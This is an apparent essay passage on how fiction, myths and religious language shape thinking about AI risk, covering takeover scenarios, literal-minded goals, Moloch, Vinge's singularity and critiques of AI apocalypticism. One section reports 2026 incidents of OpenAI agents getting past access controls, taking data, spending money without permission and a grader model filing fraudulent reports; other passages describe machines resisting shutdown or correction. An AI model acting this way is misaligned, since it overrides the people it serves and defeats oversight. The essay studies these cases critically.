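Hermann mainly argues that fictional AI usually isn't about AI. She reads Data, the android officer who wins his freedom in a trial in *Star Trek: The Next Generation*, as standing for anyone who wants to be accepted as an equal. She quotes a reading of HAL as a metaphor for organisations that can't admit their flaws and blame human error instead. Steven Spielberg's *A.I.* (2001) is a film about abandonment, in which a robot boy cast out by his adoptive family searches for his mother's love. *Ex Machina* is about what men do with power over women, though critics disagree on whether it attacks the sexism it shows or repeats it.

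Viewers who miss the metaphor treat the film as a forecast, and Hermann thinks this does practical harm because debate about robot rights draws attention away from the badly paid people who label data and screen violent material for AI companies. She is most critical of educational films that use the same devices, since viewers can mistake their clichés for science. The *Guardian* presented one short film, *The Intelligence Explosion* (2017), as raising questions about AI ethics. In it, an actor plays a robot called Günther, who becomes superintelligent and leaves for a higher plane while his makers discuss how to keep him from turning evil.

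Most of this is convincing as criticism of the films, but it doesn't settle whether the events they depict could happen. A novelist may use a flood to write about grief, but real floods still happen. Some stories are both metaphor and forecast. Kubrick may have had organisations in mind when he made HAL, but he also asked experts what computers would be able to do by 2001.

Hermann's account of the real risks is also partly out of date. In 2021 she wrote that machines have no intentions, and that the dangers lay in governments and companies using AI to score, nudge and watch people, rather than in machines acting on their own. Those uses are still dangerous, but AI companies now also run agents, systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision and sometimes do things nobody asked for.

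### The stories nobody tells

If stories reach the public based on how dramatic they are, some useful ones will be missing. *Expert views about missing AI narratives* (Chubb, Reed and Cowling, 2022) is based on interviews in the summer of 2020 with 25 scholars from fields including computing, literature, education and AI ethics. The interviews covered which stories about AI dominate, who tells them, and which are absent.

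The scholars said that the dominant stories show AI either threatening everyone or solving everything, and they blamed the media, science fiction writers and large technology companies that profit from attention. One spoke of a "story crisis". Another pointed out that AI does much of its useful work in factories, farms, supply chains and postal sorting, where neither storytellers nor the public spend much time. A third said, "A lot of the stories about AI are going to be boring stories." More than half wanted stories about AI helping artists and musicians, and others mentioned care for the elderly, the climate, and communities that facial recognition puts at greater risk from the police. One wondered how people would feel about AI if their first story about it had been *WALL-E* instead of *2001*.

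Chubb and colleagues acknowledge that the main limit of their study is that they recorded what experts believe about the stories in circulation and did not examine the stories. The interviews can't show that the missing stories would have made anyone better informed. Some of the proposed replacements would also serve an agenda, since a participant who wants tales of "human flourishing" has chosen the ending in advance, as have the contestants who write hopeful futures for a prize.

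### What detail costs

The conjunction fallacy, mentioned earlier as a hazard for readers of *AI 2027*, is easier to judge with numbers. Suppose a story about an AI takeover needs ten steps to happen in order, such as a company building the system, the system concealing its aims, and the system copying itself to other computers. If each step has an 80% chance of happening once the earlier ones have happened, the chance of the whole story is 0.8 to the tenth power, or 10.7%. An eleventh step at 80% would lower it to 8.6%.

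A detailed story about an AI takeover sounds likely when each of its steps sounds likely. The bare claim that an AI will take over somehow is less convincing, but it can't be less probable, because it is true whenever the story is and in other cases too. In an experiment that the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published in 1983, one group of professional forecasters judged the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off relations. Another group judged the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two countries would break off relations. The second group gave higher estimates, even though its scenario couldn't be more probable than the first.

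Multiplying the probabilities of an argument's steps works only if each step is a separate uncertain event. *Existential Risks* ends with an eleven-link argument that competition among machine minds could eliminate everything people value, such as play. Bostrom calls it "a suggestive narrative minus literary embellishments". Giving each link a probability of 80% would give the whole argument 8.6%, but that would be unfair to him, because one link is only a statement that humans reproduce slowly, and another is an explanation of two senses of "outcompeted".

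A story with an 11% chance of coming true does not refute the outcome it illustrates, because there may be other ways to get there. If five independent routes lead to the same outcome and each has a 10.7% chance, the chance that all five fail is 0.893^5, or 57%. The outcome then has a 43% chance, although each story about it will probably turn out false.

Much depends on whether the takeover stories are independent. They tend to share early steps, such as somebody building a superintelligence, and if that step fails, all of them fail.

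| How the five routes are related | Chance that at least one happens |
| --- | --- |
| No two can happen together | 54% |
| Independent | 43% |
| They share the first five steps and then separate | 28% |
| They are one story in five versions | 11% |

The 80% figure is invented too, and so is the number of routes. It is easy to think of five more, and just as easy to do the same for futures in which nothing goes wrong, so the arithmetic can't show whether a takeover is likely. It does show that finding flaws in one scenario, such as the invented AI in Yudkowsky and Soares's book, doesn't refute the general claim, and that making the scenario more vivid doesn't strengthen the claim.

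### Is the danger like *The Terminator*?

Many people who work on AI risk dislike the comparison with *The Terminator*. Eden, writing for the Sapience Project, a London think tank, reports that nearly all serious accounts of the singularity explicitly reject the idea of a robot uprising. In these accounts, the danger is that a superintelligence would be indifferent to people. People keep pigs in cramped cages because they like bacon, not because they want to enslave them, and hunters wiped out the sea mink without setting out to exterminate it. A superintelligence with some unrelated aim might treat people the same way. In Bostrom's standard example, well-meaning programmers give a machine the goal of making paperclips, and it converts the Earth into paperclip factories.

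Eden finds machine hatred implausible because hatred is a human trait, and there is no reason to expect it to arise spontaneously in a machine. He suggests "The Sorcerer's Apprentice" as a better tale, in which an apprentice sets a powerful force to work on a chore and can't make it stop.

Others think that the comparison is mostly fair and that denying it misleads people. Without the time travel and the metal skeletons, the premise of *The Terminator* is that a military builds an AI, puts it in charge of weapons and loses control of it, after which it kills most of humanity. People who warn of extinction from AI mean something similar, and a listener who hears "it's nothing like *The Terminator*" may think they mean something milder. Skynet's motive isn't purely hatred either, since in the second film it attacks after its frightened operators try to switch it off. Eden himself mentions theorists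 who expect advanced AI to protect itself without being programmed to, though he adds that the argument needs several assumptions.

The second group is right about how bad the outcome would be, because an indifferent machine would kill people just as a malicious one would. But the difference between malice and indifference matters for preventing that outcome. Someone who expects malice will look for hostility and relax when a system is polite and helpful, yet the paperclip machine would have seemed only diligent to its makers. The film misleads most about what happens afterwards, because its human resistance fights on for decades and wins, which neither camp expects.

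### Dismissing a claim because it sounds like fiction

Eden complains that critics of the singularity often attack the plots of films instead of the arguments, and that some have attributed those plots to writers who reject them. These critics are treating fiction as evidence against a prediction, but a robot war on screen is no evidence either way. Science fiction writers have imagined so many futures that almost any large change in technology will resemble something in print.

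When a claim about AI resembles science fiction, it is reasonable to ask where the claim came from. If someone believes, only because they saw it in a film, that an AI will suddenly become conscious and launch missiles, the belief has no support, and that is a good reason to discount it. I. J. Good's argument for an intelligence explosion also resembles fiction, but it rests on premises about machine design that anyone can examine.

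Several of the scholars who spoke to Chubb and colleagues skipped this step. One said that human-level AI was "more of a question for science fiction" than something we could realistically expect. Another called the idea that AI might replace people "absolute nonsense", because no existing system could do anything like what most humans can. That was a fair description of AI in 2020, but it didn't anticipate what systems could do by 2026.

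Yudkowsky (2008) suggests why such confidence comes easily. People who live behind a dam see fewer floods and treat the small hazards they remember as the worst possible, so they build on the flood plain, and the rare major flood is far more destructive. Nobody has ever seen humanity go extinct, and most people have met the idea only in films, so it's easy to assume that it happens only in films.

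Todd's review, which found that nearly everyone had underestimated recent AI progress, gives some idea of how much this habit may have distorted people's forecasts. The general public and superforecasters (the people with the best records at predicting geopolitical events) were furthest off. AI experts did better but still expected slower progress than occurred. In March 2025, Todd had published an article giving human-level AI a significant chance of arriving by 2030, and many readers accused him of falling for company hype. But his figures for what AI would be able to do by the end of 2026 turned out to be too cautious. A reader who expected the company leaders' six-month predictions to come true in six to eighteen months would have done well.

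None of these forecasts were about takeovers or extinction, and eighteen months is a short record. Forecasters may also have been too cautious for reasons unrelated to fiction, such as a habit of expecting trends to slow. Still, "that sounds like science fiction" would have been a bad reason to doubt predictions about AI's abilities over this period.

### The plot and the 2026 incidents

Real cases now exist to compare with the stock plot of a machine turning on its makers. By mid-October 2026, OpenAI had published 19 reports of its own agents misbehaving (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*). Researchers call this misalignment, meaning that an AI system acts on aims its developers did not intend.

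Some of it does resemble the films. Agents got past access controls, took data without permission and spent money that wasn't theirs to spend. In two cases the agent's written reasoning shows it asking whether it was allowed to do something, or whether doing it was ethical, and then going ahead. An AI that OpenAI used to grade other models tried to file fraudulent reports. Most of the incidents happened in May or June, and OpenAI did not discover or disclose them until months later. One of an earlier batch of six involved removing an "obligation to be subservient", according to Forlini (2026), in *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue*, a phrase that would fit easily into *R.U.R.*

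The motives are much less dramatic than in films. In the cases that Forlini describes most fully, the agent broke rules to finish a task that people had given it. It had no plan for freedom or conquest, and there was no sudden awakening. Human choices that films leave out also mattered. An automated grader had failed to flag some of the bad behaviour consistently, and OpenAI had let models use the live internet during training and evaluation, which it has since stopped. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, writing about a hack of the company Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents in July, thought that earlier training had probably rewarded successful cheating, because a scoring program gives credit for any cheating it doesn't detect.

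Eden's image of the sorcerer's apprentice fits these cases better than Skynet does. The cases support Hermann's advice to look at the people around the machine, but they count against her view that stories of machines getting out of control only distract from real problems. They can't show how common such behaviour is, because OpenAI could publish only the cases it had noticed. They also can't show that a more capable system would go no further than hospital statistics and a cryptocurrency wallet.

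## The case for mythic and godlike descriptions

People who describe AI through myths and gods usually do so for one of two reasons. Some use an old story as a compact model of one particular failure, as when they cite Midas to describe a wish granted too literally. Others say "godlike" to admit that they can't foresee what a much greater intelligence would do. The two uses need separate defences, because only the first involves claiming to know how things will go wrong.

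### Wishes granted to the letter

King Midas asked the god Dionysus to make everything he touched turn to gold, and then found that he couldn't eat. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, uses the story to describe machines that pursue the objective people gave them instead of the one they intended. In a 2014 online comment, he explained why he expected this. If *n* variables describe the world but the objective depends on only *k* of them, the machine will often push the rest to extreme values, because doing so doesn't set back the objective and may advance it slightly.

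Russell gave a modern example in a 2021 lecture, and the technology investor Ian Hogarth retells it in *We must slow down the race to God-like AI*, an essay for the *Financial Times* in April 2023. The United Nations asks an AI to make the oceans less acidic. Because the UN knows that objectives can go wrong, it forbids toxic by-products and harm to fish. The AI invents a self-multiplying catalyst that meets every condition, but the reaction uses up a quarter of the oxygen in the atmosphere, and everyone slowly dies. Suppose this catalyst removes 91% of the excess acid, and another would have removed 90% and left the oxygen alone. The AI would still choose the first, because its objective gives no weight to oxygen.

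The comparison with Midas is inexact. Midas was greedy, whereas the officials in Russell's example are careful and still fail. Midas could ask Dionysus to take the gift back, but Russell expects a superintelligent machine with the wrong objective to successfully resist correction. Midas also stated his wish in words, while developers mostly shape today's systems with examples and scores. Current language models encode the fact that people need oxygen, so the overly literal part is more often the scoring program used in training, as in Bengio's explanation of the Hugging Face hack.

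In *God & Golem, Inc.*, Wiener preferred "The Monkey's Paw", a horror story by W. W. Jacobs. A couple use a magic paw to wish for £200. Soon a man from their son's factory tells them that their son has died in an accident there and that the company is offering them £200. Wiener wrote that magic is "singularly literal-minded" and grants "what you ask for, not what you should have asked for". He expected learning machines to be just as literal. A machine programmed to win a war game would pursue victory even if that meant exterminating its own side, unless the definition of victory included survival. He feared that the United States and the Soviet Union were considering using such machines to decide when to launch nuclear weapons.

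Wiener also said that literal-mindedness is most dangerous when nobody can inspect a machine until it has finished, because the first sign of a mistake may be the disaster itself. People usually check their progress and change course, which limits the damage from a badly stated aim. Wiener said he would hate to ride in the first self-steering car unless it had a handle for taking over before it hit a tree. He thought fail-safe devices were useful against dangers people already understood, but of little value against ones nobody had recognised.

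The paw is a worse model than Midas in one respect. In Jacobs's story, a holy man enchanted it to show that defying fate is foolish, so every wish has to end badly. An ordinary machine is not designed to teach a lesson, and many carelessly worded requests turn out fine. Unlike the paw, Russell's point about neglected variables gives a reason to expect trouble from powerful optimisers in particular.

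Wiener called the machine the modern counterpart of the golem of Prague, but that legend fits a different failure, in which a safeguard depends on one person's memory. In the version that The Wilson Quarterly's *Ignorance and Bliss* retells, Rabbi Löw brings a clay figure to life by putting a slip of paper with God's name in its mouth. He takes the slip out every Friday evening so that the golem can rest on the Sabbath, until one Friday he forgets and the golem runs wild. The legend is less useful for thinking about a machine that could copy itself or argue against being switched off, since the golem does neither.

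### The broom that keeps fetching water

In Goethe's poem "The Sorcerer's Apprentice", a lazy boy enchants a broom to fill a water butt and then can't remember the words that stop it. When he splits the broom with an axe, both halves go on fetching water. His wish was sensible, but he started a process he couldn't stop, and using force doubled the problem.

In a talk published in 2017, Nate Soares, Yudkowsky's co-author, explained why a clever machine might put unlimited effort into a task that sounds limited, such as filling a water butt. In his example, the broom scores 1 if the butt is full and 0 if it isn't, and it tries to maximise its expected score. When the butt looks full, the broom may still be only 99.9% sure, because its eyes could be wrong or there could be a leak. Another bucket might raise that to 99.99%, and flooding the floor doesn't lower the score. Being switched off would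 lower the expected score, so a broom clever enough to see this would also have a reason to prevent it.

This goes well beyond Goethe, whose broom doesn't know that anyone wants to stop it. This also describes an ideal maximiser, whereas real systems often give up or declare a task finished too early. The poem's ending is misleading too, because with a new technology there may be nobody who knows how to stop it. In the poem, the sorcerer comes home and says the right words, a rescue that Wiener called a *deus ex machina*.

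The psychologist Steven Pinker lists the sorcerer's apprentice among centuries of technology scares, along with Frankenstein, HAL and the Y2K bug. He says that AI dystopias "project a parochial alpha-male psychology onto the concept of intelligence". That is a fair criticism of Skynet, but the apprentice's broom is appealing as a model because it does harm without pride, resentment or a wish to rule.

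### Moloch, the demon nobody obeys

Some disasters have no single machine or owner at fault. In *Meditations on Moloch*, Alexander (2014) borrows the name of a Canaanite god associated with child sacrifice from Allen Ginsberg's poem "Howl" and uses it for what he calls multipolar traps. In these traps, competitors who sacrifice some other value to get ahead outdo those who don't, until everyone has sacrificed it and nobody is ahead.

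The essay's clearest example is a lake with 1,000 fish farms. Each would earn $1,000 a month in clean water, but each farm's waste costs every farm $1 a month, so none of them earns anything. If every farm runs a filter that costs $300 a month, each earns $700. But whatever the others do, a farmer who switches the filter off saves $300 and loses only $1 to the added pollution. Every farmer therefore has a reason to switch off, and they all end up earning nothing again, which none of them wanted.

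People concerned about AI apply the same reasoning to developers. If careful testing delays a product and a rival skips it, the careful company may lose customers and investors, even though every company would prefer that they all test. The image of a demon is useful because it lets people blame these incentives instead of a villain, since replacing a chief executive with a kinder one changes little if the incentives stay the same.

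But a demon sounds unbeatable, while the lake's problem could be solved by a rule that every farm must run its filter, or by an agreement that the farmers could enforce. There are only a handful of leading AI companies, compared with a thousand farms, which makes agreement easier, though the companies are spread across rival countries. Nintil's *Slaying Alexander's Moloch* objects that Alexander seems to assume people are wholly selfish, and that making them 95% selfish would change the result. If that means valuing another farmer's dollar at five cents, it isn't enough to save the lake. Switching off the filter would save a farmer $300 and cost about $51, including the value the farmer places on the others' losses. The farmer would have to value the others' dollars at about 30 cents to keep the filter on, although five cents would be enough if filters cost $50. How hard the problem is to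 solve depends on such numbers, which the name Moloch leaves out.

Alexander's remedy is also mythic. He thinks humanity's best chance is to build a "Gardener", an entity powerful enough to protect human values from competition. Its builders would first have to solve the Midas problem of specifying goals that match what people actually want.

### The shoggoth and its mask

A cartoon popular among AI researchers shows a shoggoth, a shapeless, many-eyed monster from H. P. Lovecraft's fiction, holding up a smiley face. Hogarth reads the face as the polite chatbot the public meets and the monster as the system behind it, which nobody fully understands. The image matches how developers make these systems. They first pretrain a model to predict enormous amounts of text of every kind, then use much less training to teach it to act as a helpful assistant. A chatbot's politeness is therefore weak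 evidence of what the model would do in situations the later training didn't cover.

Lovecraft's story fits AI better than the cartoon shows. In *At the Mountains of Madness* (1936), an ancient species breeds the shoggoths as slaves, and they learn to imitate their masters' voices and eventually rebel. The cartoon leaves out the rebellion and depicts a mind that is alien but not necessarily hostile.

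The idea that the model is alien is also partly a guess. It learned from human writing, and Wright (2026) reports in *The God Test* that research on the insides of language models suggests they resemble human minds in some basic respects. The image of a mask is too simple, because later training changes the same network that pretraining produced. No untouched creature remains underneath with its own hidden wishes. The cartoon shows the friendly behaviour as shallow, but researchers have to test how deep it goes in each model.

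### Vinge's wall across the future

Vinge made the best-known argument for treating superintelligence as something beyond description. Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, a paper for a symposium sponsored by NASA, argues roughly as follows:

1. People will soon create minds more intelligent than their own. Vinge said he would be surprised if this happened before 2005 or after 2030.
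2. Those minds will then drive progress, including the creation of still more intelligent minds in still less time. This is Good's intelligence explosion.
3. Nobody can prevent this. Any country that bans the technology will leave its advantages to another, and nobody could safely confine a mind that thinks a million times faster than its guards.
4. People foresee events by running models of the world in their heads, and those models won't work for a world run by much greater minds.

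He concludes that there is a point where "our models must be discarded and a new reality rules".

Vinge wrote that the first step might fail. If single neurons compute far more than most people believed, the hardware of 1993 might be ten orders of magnitude short of a brain, and progress might level off before anything "woke up". The third step makes the event unavoidable but doesn't affect whether people could understand it. The godlike description depends on the fourth step, which Vinge never argued for directly. He wrote that he had "only analogies to point to" for what would happen a month or two after the singularity.

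Vinge uses one of those analogies to distinguish two kinds of superhuman mind. A "weakly superhuman" mind is a human mind running faster, while a "strongly superhuman" one differs in quality. He asks whether a dog's mind, run at very high speed through a thousand years of dog life, would ever arrive at a human insight. If it wouldn't, more speed can't close every gap between minds. He thought most speculation about superintelligence covered only the weak kind.

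Vinge also offered evidence from his own trade. He said science fiction writers who tried to extrapolate technology carefully had begun to feel "an opaque wall across the future". He had run into this problem early, when he published "Bookworm, Run!" (1966), a story about a chimpanzee with computer-boosted intelligence, and then tried to write about the first human to get the same treatment. The editor John W. Campbell replied, "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." *Vinge's Law*, a reference page on LessWrong, reprints Vinge's account. He concluded that writers should keep such characters offstage or show them as children, in disguise or senile. In an interview with Strange Horizons, he said that readers can often spot where an author has added something to keep the future intelligible.

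Campbell's objection is convincing for writing that shows a brilliant character's reasoning step by step, because the author has to produce that reasoning. Authors can partly get around this limit. The novelist Larry Niven observed that a character can solve in seconds a puzzle that took the author months, which imitates speed but not a better kind of thinking.

The objection is weaker as evidence about whether we can predict what superhuman minds will do. Classics of Science Fiction's *If We Can't Imagine Human Superintelligence, Can We Describe It in Fiction?* (2025) calls Campbell's view "silly", since he had published stories about space travel decades before NASA existed. People can't imagine being a dog either, but they can still study what dogs sense and do. Vinge's own paper makes specific predictions even though he places superhuman minds behind an opaque wall. He expects strongly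 superhuman minds to copy and merge parts of themselves and to communicate far faster than speech allows.

Vinge ends by quoting the physicist Freeman Dyson, who used the word "God" for a mind that has outgrown our ability to understand it. Of the three attributes in godlike framing, his definition includes only incomprehensibility. A god in Dyson's sense needn't know everything or be able to do much. This is the most defensible version of godlike language because it makes the smallest claim, though it doesn't show that any AI would pass beyond human comprehension.

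### Lem's silent minds

The Polish novelist Stanisław Lem wrote about superior minds without pretending to understand them. In *Solaris* (1961), scientists have spent generations studying an ocean that covers a distant planet and seems to think. They have filled libraries with descriptions of the huge shapes it forms, but agree on almost nothing else about it. After they bombard it with X-rays, copies of people from their memories appear on the research station, including the narrator's dead wife. Lem never reveals whether these are gifts, experiments, punishments or something humans have no word for. Near the end, the narrator imagines an imperfect god, limited in knowledge and power, who may make mistakes. Lem thus kept a mind mysterious without making it all-knowing or almighty.

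*Golem XIV* (1981) is closer to AI. The American military builds a series of ever more intelligent computers to plan its wars, but Golem XIV has no interest in war. It ends up at MIT, where it lectures on human failings and its own nature. A still more advanced machine, Honest Annie, won't talk to people at all. Then Golem falls silent too, and the scholar who writes the afterword can't tell whether it has broken down, died or moved on to something else.

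Lem didn't escape Campbell's problem entirely. Golem's lectures are witty and difficult, but they still read like the work of a very clever human. Lem deals with this by having Golem simplify itself for its audience, so readers see only the part of its mind that people can follow and have to infer the rest from its silence. Vinge advised keeping the superman offstage, and Lem does this with most of Golem's mind. As thought experiments, both novels counter the assumption that a superior mind must want to rule people, serve them or explain itself. They can't show that a real one would be as remote, because Lem chose to make these minds silent.

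### Ants, dogs and chimpanzees

Writers who can't describe a superior mind often describe an inferior one instead. Vinge wrote that Mark Twain could have predicted television but a dog never could. He also wrote that an ultraintelligent machine would not be humanity's tool, any more than people are the tools of "rabbits or robins or chimpanzees".

The comparison shows that minds can differ so much that one can't grasp ideas the other finds easy, and that the weaker mind may not know what it is missing. A dog that watches its owners sign a mortgage doesn't know that compound interest exists. The comparison also illustrates Eden's point about indifference. Chimpanzees are stronger than people, but whether their forests survive depends mostly on human decisions.

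The comparison with animals also assumes that a superintelligence couldn't explain its ideas to people. Nobody can explain a mortgage to a dog, but people have language, writing and mathematics, and can ask a cleverer mind for an explanation. They may be able to follow, slowly and with help, ideas they could never have found themselves, or there may be ideas that no explanation could get across. The comparison can't show which is true, because the less intelligent animals in it don't have language like ours.

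Even without language, animals predict people quite well on matters that concern them. A dog that sees its lead come off the hook knows it is going for a walk. Ants thrive in kitchens without knowing anything about human purposes. If a superintelligence is to people as people are to animals, we should expect people to foresee some of what it does, even if they misunderstand its reasons.

The choice of animal also largely determines the conclusion. People step on ants without noticing, keep dogs as family, and both protect and experiment on chimpanzees. Comparing humans to ants therefore assumes an enormous gap and complete indifference, while comparing them to dogs assumes affection. These comparisons also leave out the fact that people build AI, whereas none of these animals built us. Chimpanzees had no say in what humans would value, but AI developers choose the training data and can test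 a system before they release it, though they may do both badly.

### Who calls AI godlike, and why

Company heads use religious language about AI, and so do its critics and people who worry about it. Sam Altman of OpenAI has spoken of a "magic intelligence in the sky", and Labowe-Stoll reports that Arthur Mensch, head of the French company Mistral, said AI is "about creating God". Three people who warn about AI have used similar words, each meaning something different by them.

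Hogarth makes the clearest case. He adopted "God-like AI" because he felt that the three-letter acronym "AGI" (artificial general intelligence) did not convey the scale of what it described. He defines it as a superintelligent computer that learns and develops by itself, understands its surroundings without supervision, and can transform the world. This definition is about ability and power, and does not require the machine to know everything. He adds only that it "could be" beyond human control or understanding.

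Hogarth wanted to alarm people into slowing down. His essay proposes that such systems be developed only in a highly secure, isolated facility, and that nothing leave it until researchers have proved it safe. He had invested in more than 50 AI start-ups, including Anthropic, so he was criticising a race he had helped to fund. His definition of "God-like" is specific enough to argue with, and replacing the term with "superintelligent and able to transform the world" would remove the alarm without changing the meaning.

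Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for work that led to modern AI, made a much vaguer claim. "It really is godlike," he says in the Associated Press article *AI apocalypse?* (Fauria, 2025). The quotation follows a sentence about the rising stakes of AI, and it isn't clear whether "it" means today's systems, future ones or the act of creating them. Hinton wants the public to press politicians to act, and he says, "We're trying to wake people up." That purpose may justify strong language, but "godlike" doesn't specify which of a god's attributes people should worry about. According to the article, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, prefers "powerful AI", a duller term that makes it easier to ask what the AI is powerful enough to do.

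Wright, a journalist who has written several books on religion and evolution, makes the largest claim. *The God Test* treats AI as a threshold in the history of life on Earth, not just in the history of technology. He attributes the idea of AI as "a kind of God" to people he calls "sci-fi AI doomers", but the test in his title is one that people have to pass. He argues that the future, like some gods of the past, may demand that people become better and punish them terribly if they fail. He wants readers to feel awe, a word that once meant terror, later meant reverence mixed with fear, and now usually means wonder.

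Wright therefore uses the word for almost the opposite reason to Vinge. He says the "opaqueness" suggested by "singularity" is misleading, because the paths ahead are discernible and the choices are clear. He uses the image of a god to convey scale and moral demand, and he needs the future to be fairly understandable, since people can't pass a test they don't understand. In *Scaling Laws*, a podcast from the legal publication Lawfare, Rozenshtein and Wright (2026) discuss what passing would require, including new forms of international governance and a wider moral outlook. In *The God Test*, a mostly friendly review, Bayesian Investor (2026) found this advice "underwhelming" beside the talk of cosmic importance and wished that Wright had said which AI policies to adopt.

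## The case against godlike descriptions, and what they may hide

Critics of godlike language make two complaints. One is that talk of superintelligence copies the pattern of religious prophecy, so people should trust its forecasts less. The other is that the language draws attention away from the companies that build AI, their workers and the harm these companies do. The second complaint could be right even if the forecasts came true.

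### Salvation by software

Robert Geraci, a scholar of religion, calls the pattern "Apocalyptic AI". He draws mainly on popular science books by the roboticist Hans Moravec and the inventor Ray Kurzweil. Geraci and Robinson (2019), in *Introduction to the Symposium on Artificial Intelligence and Apocalypticism*, divide the belief into four parts: mind and body are separate, and the mind is what matters; people are trapped in bodies that learn slowly and then die; a glorious world of computation will end this misery; and people will enter that world by "uploading", or copying their minds into machines.

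Geraci (2010) argued in *The Popular Appeal of Apocalyptic AI* that Moravec's and Kurzweil's predictions about AI have much the same plot as ancient Jewish and Christian writings such as 4 Ezra and the Book of Revelation. An apocalypse in this older sense is good news for the faithful, who suffer in a corrupt world until God replaces it with a new kingdom, where they live for ever in purified bodies. Moravec and Kurzweil even promise a resurrection, in which machines simulate the dead so closely that the copies count as the same people.

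In *Apocalyptic AI*, Geraci also looked at how far the belief had spread, drawing on interviews with roboticists, AI researchers and users of the virtual world Second Life. In a survey he ran through robotics websites, 30% of enthusiasts had read at least one book of this kind, though they may not have believed it. At Carnegie Mellon University, where Moravec had worked, many roboticists told him they had never discussed the subject. He accepts that these beliefs have no bearing on the details of robotics research.

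The parallels are close for uploading, and Kurzweil himself has spoken of a "spiritual quest". The cause is harder to establish. Geraci thinks these hopes come from the Jewish and Christian culture around the authors, most of whom reject God. But someone who had never heard of Revelation might also not want to die and hope that a machine could help. The pattern fits warnings of extinction less well, because in the ancient texts God has already settled on a happy outcome, while in Yudkowsky and Soares's book everyone dies unless people choose to stop building the machine.

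### Blessed by the algorithm

Beth Singler, an anthropologist at the University of Zurich, studies what ordinary users say about AI as well as what futurists write. For *Blessed by the algorithm* (Singler, 2020), she searched Twitter for the title phrase and found 181 tweets from September 2014 to October 2019, which she sorted by hand into seven types. Video makers felt blessed when a platform showed their work to many people, and listeners felt blessed when a platform recommended a good song. In March 2018, a Twitter executive set off the largest burst of tweets by quoting a driver for the ride company Lyft who had been "blessed by the algorithm" with a good day's work.

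Most of the tweets added little to the phrase. By Singler's counts, 26 had some other religious element, such as an altar or a prayer, and four mentioned science fiction. Only seven tweets from the same period complained of being "cursed by the algorithm". Singler argues that jokes and metaphors still matter, because online talk can help a new religious movement seem legitimate. She discusses the tweets alongside the Turing Church, a group whose co-founder Giulio Prisco hopes that humanity will find gods among the stars, build gods and become gods. But a driver who says "blessed" may just mean "lucky", and Singler doesn't claim that the phrase is spreading or changing what people believe.

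Some futurists deny that superintelligent AI resembles a god at all. Singler quotes Mitchell Howe on the "Sysop", an imagined AI that would run the world much as an operating system runs a computer. Howe pointed out that it would expect no worship and would take orders from mortals. In an interview, Farsight's *Deus in Machina*, Singler adds that AI looks godlike only to people who reduce God to a list of powers, such as knowing everything and being able to do anything. Theologians have usually meant much more by God than these powers.

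### A cult with good arguments

Maciej Cegłowski, a programmer and essayist, used the comparison with religion to criticize the fear of superintelligence in a 2016 talk. Boing Boing's *Is the AI apocalypse a religion in disguise?* (2026) quotes his name for that fear, "Religion 2.0", which offers immortality and a God you build yourself. He also called AI risk "string theory for computer programmers", because it was fun to think about and nobody could test it by experiment.

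In a passage that (Roughly) Daily (2023) reprints, Cegłowski admits that the believers "can argue you into the ground" and wonders whether very clever people are prone to religious conversion on this subject. He recommends taking an outside view, which means judging the people who make an argument instead of the argument itself. For example, if strangers in robes come to the door and announce that a UFO will land in two years, you don't have to refute their evidence before you send them away.

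Cegłowski's opening example doesn't support this advice. *Superintelligence* (2016), the text of his talk on Idle Words, begins with the physicists of 1945, who wondered whether an atomic bomb might start a reaction in the air's nitrogen and burn up the atmosphere. To outsiders, this would have sounded like any other prophecy of the world ending in fire, but the physicists took it seriously and settled it by calculation. Nobody can do the equivalent calculation for superintelligence, which is a reason to distrust confident predictions of doom and confident dismissals alike. Cegłowski's point about experiments is also dated. Researchers can now test whether AI systems cheat or resist correction, although such tests can't settle what a far more capable system would do.

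In *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2024), the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres argue that the promise of utopia gives companies an excuse for harming marginalised people now. The acronym covers seven overlapping movements, including transhumanism, effective altruism and longtermism, which gives great moral weight to people in the far future. Gebru and Torres trace the ambition to build AGI to these movements, and the movements to twentieth-century eugenics.

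The seven movements disagree about a great deal, and some members want to speed AI up while others want to halt it. But Gebru and Torres's engineering argument doesn't depend on the history. They say that engineers can test a system built for a defined task, but nobody can properly test one that is supposed to do everything. Lindsay (2025) likewise complains in *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology* that definitions of AGI range from human-level intelligence to a new form of life. Whatever a system's builders believe, a safety test does need a definition of what the system is for.

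### Whether the likeness counts against the forecasts

In *The AI Apocalypse* (2026), an essay for the Social Science Research Council, Thelot describes an apocalyptic story in six stages: a soiled world, a prophecy, a time of trials, a threat to human survival, a rescue and a utopia. Because fears about superintelligence fit these stages, Thelot concludes that the fears should matter less to policymakers and are more interesting as "an expression of repressed ancient anxieties".

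But true warnings can fit the stages too, especially since Thelot allows the rescue to be a change in how people regulate a technology. In 1974, chemists correctly warned that gases from spray cans and refrigerators would damage the ozone layer. A hole opened over Antarctica, governments agreed to phase out the gases, and the layer began to recover. That story has a polluted world, a prophecy, a threat and a rescue.

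How much the likeness should lower confidence in a prediction depends on how often true warnings share it. Suppose 90% of false predictions of catastrophe fit the six stages, and 60% of true ones do. Someone who gave a prediction a 50% chance should then lower that to 40% on learning that it fits, because its odds are multiplied by 60/90, or two-thirds. These figures are invented and don't measure the real effect, but the likeness would justify ignoring a warning only if true warnings hardly ever took this form.

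In his 2018 essay *Engineering Prophecies*, Geraci argues that no apocalyptic vision has come true, so there is little reason to believe the latest ones. This argument is weak against predictions of extinction, because nobody would be left to record that one was correct, but it works better against promises of paradise, which survivors could confirm. Geraci grants that Moravec and Kurzweil, unlike a man reporting a dream, can point to measurable technical progress. But he thought the remaining leap was far too large, and his example of AI at work in 2018 was a program that suggested short replies to emails. AI has advanced a great deal since then, but it has not produced immortal minds in robot bodies.

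A fairer test is to compare the evidence behind different predictions of disaster, as *The credibility of apocalyptic claims* does for those of evangelical Christians, climate scientists and AI researchers. It suggests that buried religious stories may lead people to overrate AI's dangers relative to those of climate change. That may be so, but climate scientists also predict catastrophe, and people should believe them because of their measurements.

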